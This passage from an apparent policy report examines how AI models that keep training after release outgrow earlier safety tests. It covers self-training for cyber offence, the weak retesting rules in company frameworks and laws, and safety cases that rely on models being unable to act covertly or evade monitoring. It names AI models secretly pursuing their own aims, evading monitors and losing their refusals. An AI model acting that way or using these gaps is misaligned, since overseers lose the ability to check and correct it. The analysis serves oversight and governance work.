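|---|---|
| Every doubling adds 3 points | 50% |
| The next doubling adds 3 points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before | 36% |
| Every doubling adds 3 points at first, but after five doublings the score jumps to 85% | At least 85% |

If progress slows, the 20-point margin is more than three times the size needed, and the developer might restrict a fairly safe model. If there is a jump, the margin is much too small. The tester's measurements would look the same in all three cases.

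Small errors in the trend also add up. At 4 points per doubling instead of 3, the margin would be 27 points instead of 20. If a new method made each hour of self-training ten times as effective, the loop would have the equivalent of 1,000 times the tested computing, which is about 10 doublings, or 30 points at 3 points per doubling. Epoch AI's tenfold gain can't simply be used in this calculation because it refers to the computing for a model's original training, and a tenfold increase there could have a very different effect from a tenfold increase in self-training.

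A hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, is also far beyond what the experiments on reinforcement learning support. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts covered only one to one and a half doublings, and Cheng and colleagues' covered slightly less than one. A margin based on 6.6 doublings is better than none, but it is mostly a guess about the shape of the curve.

### Cyber offence, where a program can check success

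Hacking is well suited to self-training because it is usually obvious when an attack has worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that attackers also have strong financial reasons to pay for more computing. The main limit is whether they can retry an attack, which is easy on a copy of a program but not on a real login page that locks the account after a few failures.

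The team gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen programming model 54 practice challenges from a high school hacking competition, and it solved 33 in a single run. The team then fine-tuned it on those 33 successes, without help from people or stronger models. After five passes through this dataset, the model did better on separate test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, its answers had become less varied, which lowered its score when it had many attempts.

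With eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, the most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, rather than to change its weights. This raised the score from 58% to more than 81%, a relative gain of over 40%. Some of that gain came from repeated attempts, since the baseline allowed only one. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have underestimated what an attacker could achieve even on this small budget.

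In cyber offence, the premises about computing and methods are weak because an attacker can keep turning computing into checked examples and try many methods to see what works. Whether the premise about information holds depends on the target. If the target is widely used software, the tester can practise on the same program. But attackers can also study a private network and build a copy to practise on, as Wei and colleagues describe, and the tester won't have that copy.

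The automatic check helps the tester too. A developer can run the loop on many targets, measure success with little effort and fit curves to the results. The developer can also repeat the runs to estimate how much the results vary.

### Biology, where success needs laboratory work

For many biological tasks, a computer can't determine whether a plan would work, so someone has to carry out the experiment, which takes time, materials and skill. A model that trains only on its own plans gets no reliable signal about which ones are good. Similarly, Epoch AI found that on ordinary benchmarks, training to reason generally helped more when answers were easy to check, as in mathematics, than in creative writing.

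This makes the bound more plausible for a closed loop in biology. More compute can improve a model's general reasoning and use of published knowledge, but it can't replace missing experimental results. A tester with good documents and expert examples may well have better data than the loop.

If people add laboratory results to the self-training loop, the tester would lack the information that matters most and couldn't reproduce it without doing the same experiments. Automation could make such loops faster. Davidson and colleagues describe a GPT-4 system from 2023 that planned chemical experiments, wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot and interpreted the results. The system didn't update its weights, but its records could have served as training data.

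| Premise | Cyber offence | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's data are as good | Doubtful, because the loop can produce many checked examples | Plausible until the loop receives laboratory results |
| The tester has enough computing | Doubtful for a long loop | Less important where experiments are the main limit |
| No better method appears | Doubtful, because attackers can test new methods quickly | Uncertain, but slow experiments also slow the testing of methods |
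| The loop gains no new information | Plausible for public software, but not for private networks | Plausible for a closed loop, but not for one with laboratory results |
| The trained model shows its full ability | Easier to check, because success is clear | Hard to check without experiments |

Some work in biology doesn't need a laboratory at every step. Protein models, for example, can train directly on sequence data, so access to data matters more for them than access to a laboratory.

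The remedies are weaker for laboratory skills than for cyber offence. A developer can't run a self-training loop in advance if it depends on experiments that nobody has done yet. Extrapolating from short runs and adding safety margins both require a score, and most available scores come from written questions. If a model improves by 20 points on a multiple-choice test about laboratory methods, the tester still won't know how much more often its instructions would lead to a successful experiment.

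## What safety frameworks and laws require when a model changes after release

Most rules about testing AI models take effect when a developer releases one. In a hypothetical case, a freight company downloads an open-weights model about the size of gpt-oss-120b. Every night, a coding agent fine-tunes the model on the day's work and puts the new version into service, much as the agent in Irregular's experiment replaced its own model. The agent checks only whether the model has got better at planning shipments. After a year, the company is running the 365th version, and nobody has checked whether it has gained a dangerous ability or stopped refusing dangerous requests. The main company frameworks and laws do not seem to require anyone to run those checks.

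### What the developers have promised

Anthropic used to have a rule for this kind of gradual change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure what such improvements added. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

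The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has neither trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly", and its rules on timing don't mention fine-tuning.

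Anthropic's policy compares a model with those already analysed, which helps with slow change. Suppose a model scores 20% on a dangerous task when Anthropic analyses it, then gains 0.2 points a night. No version is much better than the one before, but after 90 nights the score is 38%. That 18-point gain could count as significant, but someone would still have to measure it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers updated models as well as new ones, if they could plausibly reach a threshold of dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address. Enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights can make an earlier assessment out of date, and a small update needs a new assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework doesn't set a fixed interval between assessments. OpenAI plans to rely on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and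 to check those tests periodically with deeper studies.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to give a model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, set a target of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 edition instead calls for a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

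DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous, as a safety margin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how this worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. This may be reasonable for DeepMind's own progress, but it has no obvious connection to how fast a customer's agent might improve a downloaded model.

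The freight company's model wouldn't reach the AI companies' thresholds for self-improvement either, because those require a large acceleration in AI development. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. A model could regain a dangerous skill overnight without affecting either measure.

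### What the laws add

Frameworks like these have become a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The laws put most of the responsibility on the original developer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on later changes to a model. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must update their assessment if their reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for example because of further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer. The Code also calls for lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as after a certain time or amount of training. The safety margin must allow for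 improvements after the assessment.

The freight company would have these duties only if it became the provider of a modified model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when a modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. Using eight of these chips for eight hours a night, the agent would take about 30 years to reach that level, even if every night counted towards the total. The duties also apply only to models with systemic risk, and gpt-oss-120b is probably too small for the Act to presume that it poses such a risk.

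The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. The agents in PostTrainBench, and the researchers who restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses, needed far fewer than 700,000 chip-hours. The Commission's threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes nearly all the self-training a customer is likely to do.

If the company used a much larger model that did count as a systemic risk, the original developer would still have to monitor it after release. A material change in how people use the model can also require a new assessment. But a developer can't see what happens on a customer's own computers, so it may never learn about the nightly training.

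California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves large developers to explain how they decide what is substantial. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries could help with a model that keeps learning inside an AI company, but not with the freight company's model, because the freight company hasn't done nearly enough training to count as the developer of a model the law covers.

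New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so it would probably treat the freight company the same way. However, it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These reports can reveal problems that nobody tested for, but only after an incident has happened.

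| Framework or law | Does later training by the developer count? | Regular interval | Margin for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If the model becomes significantly more capable or risky | Risk Report every three to six months | None specified |
| OpenAI | Yes, including small updates with unexpectedly large gains | None fixed | None specified |
| Google DeepMind | If performance improves materially | Regular, but no length given | Alert threshold below the dangerous level |
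| EU Code of Practice | If it undermines the earlier assessment | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Required, but no size given |
| California's SB 53 | If the modification is substantial | None for retesting a released model | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California | Probably the same as in California | None |

### Weights that change all day

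None of these texts defines a new version for a model that never stops learning, which is already a practical problem. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developer trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions and releases a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours, which would amount to more than 2,000 versions in six months.

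Cursor Tab does a narrow job and is unlikely to become dangerous, but companies have strong commercial reasons to train models this way. Cursor Tab now makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft, which uses a similar method to match drivers with passengers, credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Other companies will probably want the same benefits from more capable models.

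Goemans and colleagues argue that rules centred on models will miss a growing share of the improvements made after release. They expect continual learning to make this worse, because users could deliberately feed a model harmful data, or the model could lose its safety training by accident. They want to keep testing models before release and also regulate the organisations that run them, the agents that act for people, and the cloud services that supply the computing.

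This would apply more directly to the freight company. A rule about agents could require a person to approve each new set of weights. A cloud provider might notice a nightly training job and ask what it was for, though not if the company used its own chips. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that such measures face practical, legal and technical obstacles, some of which may be impossible to overcome.

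### When a safety argument stops being valid

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

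In April 2026, outside reviewers asked how long such an argument stays valid. They pointed out that DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities described as missing in the argument, because those abilities also make products more useful. They recommended that a safety case include a justified period of validity and a description of the behaviour that would show the case no longer held. For a model that learns every night, passing a stealth test it had previously failed could be one such sign. The reviewers also asked whether "the model" included its memory and tools, which was unclear in the published argument.

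The claim that severe harm requires great stealth has been disputed. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. Both failures came from changes to systems already in use, so an unchecked update can do great damage even if it adds no dangerous ability.

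Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. In an October 2026 review, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

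A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities holds only while those limits last. Monitoring can stay in place after the weights change, although a more capable model may be better at evading it. But if a company calls a model safe mainly because the model can't hide what it does, further training could remove that reason. The model could gain this ability between two tests, as suddenly as performance improved on the Manufactoria puzzles. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its argument.

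This means METR's conclusion can't be assumed to hold for versions that have kept learning, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong about the models METR reviewed.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a trial in which, for 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to prevent AI from speeding up its own development without limit, and presents steps like this as a first move towards them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

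Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI can fully improve itself, so the waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation of AI progress and estimated that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. Researchers would lose little time because they could keep using the previous, slightly worse model.

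The wait could still help testing by giving evaluators two weeks before a new model starts to influence its successors. But it depends on training ending on a particular day. If a model learned every night and each version started a new wait, Anthropic could never use it for this research. There would be no wait if no single night's training counted as an advance. A better rule for such a model might start a new wait when its abilities had changed by a set amount since its last full test.

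### The case against frequent retesting

Testing every version thoroughly would be impractical. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even though the reviewers only assessed an existing argument and didn't run the model tests themselves. A system like Cursor Tab would have gone through more than a thousand versions by the time they finished. Automated tests take much less work, but they work badly for dangers that only an expert or a laboratory can assess.

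Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If the freight company ran 20 tests every night, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a dangerous change, it would get about 73 false alarms a year. If each one stopped the new version from going into service, staff would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms. The company could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would miss more dangerous changes.

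Delaying an update for testing can make a system less safe as well as less useful. If the update would fix a security flaw, or make the model again refuse requests it had started to accept, a long test keeps the worse version in service. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The same could happen among companies that use the models if only some of them pay for tests.

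Replacing tests with constant monitoring is also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. That may be justified for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but it would be hard to justify for most software that plans shipments.

These are good reasons not to require a full assessment every night, but they don't justify testing a model only once. The freight company could run a few quick tests on each version, including some that check whether it still refuses harmful requests, and compare the results with those of the last fully assessed version. A large change in the results would trigger a new full assessment, as would a new source of data, a new training method or a set amount of further training. The company would also need a fixed deadline for the next full assessment, because the quick tests might miss an important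 change. It could keep the last fully assessed weights and return to them if something went wrong.
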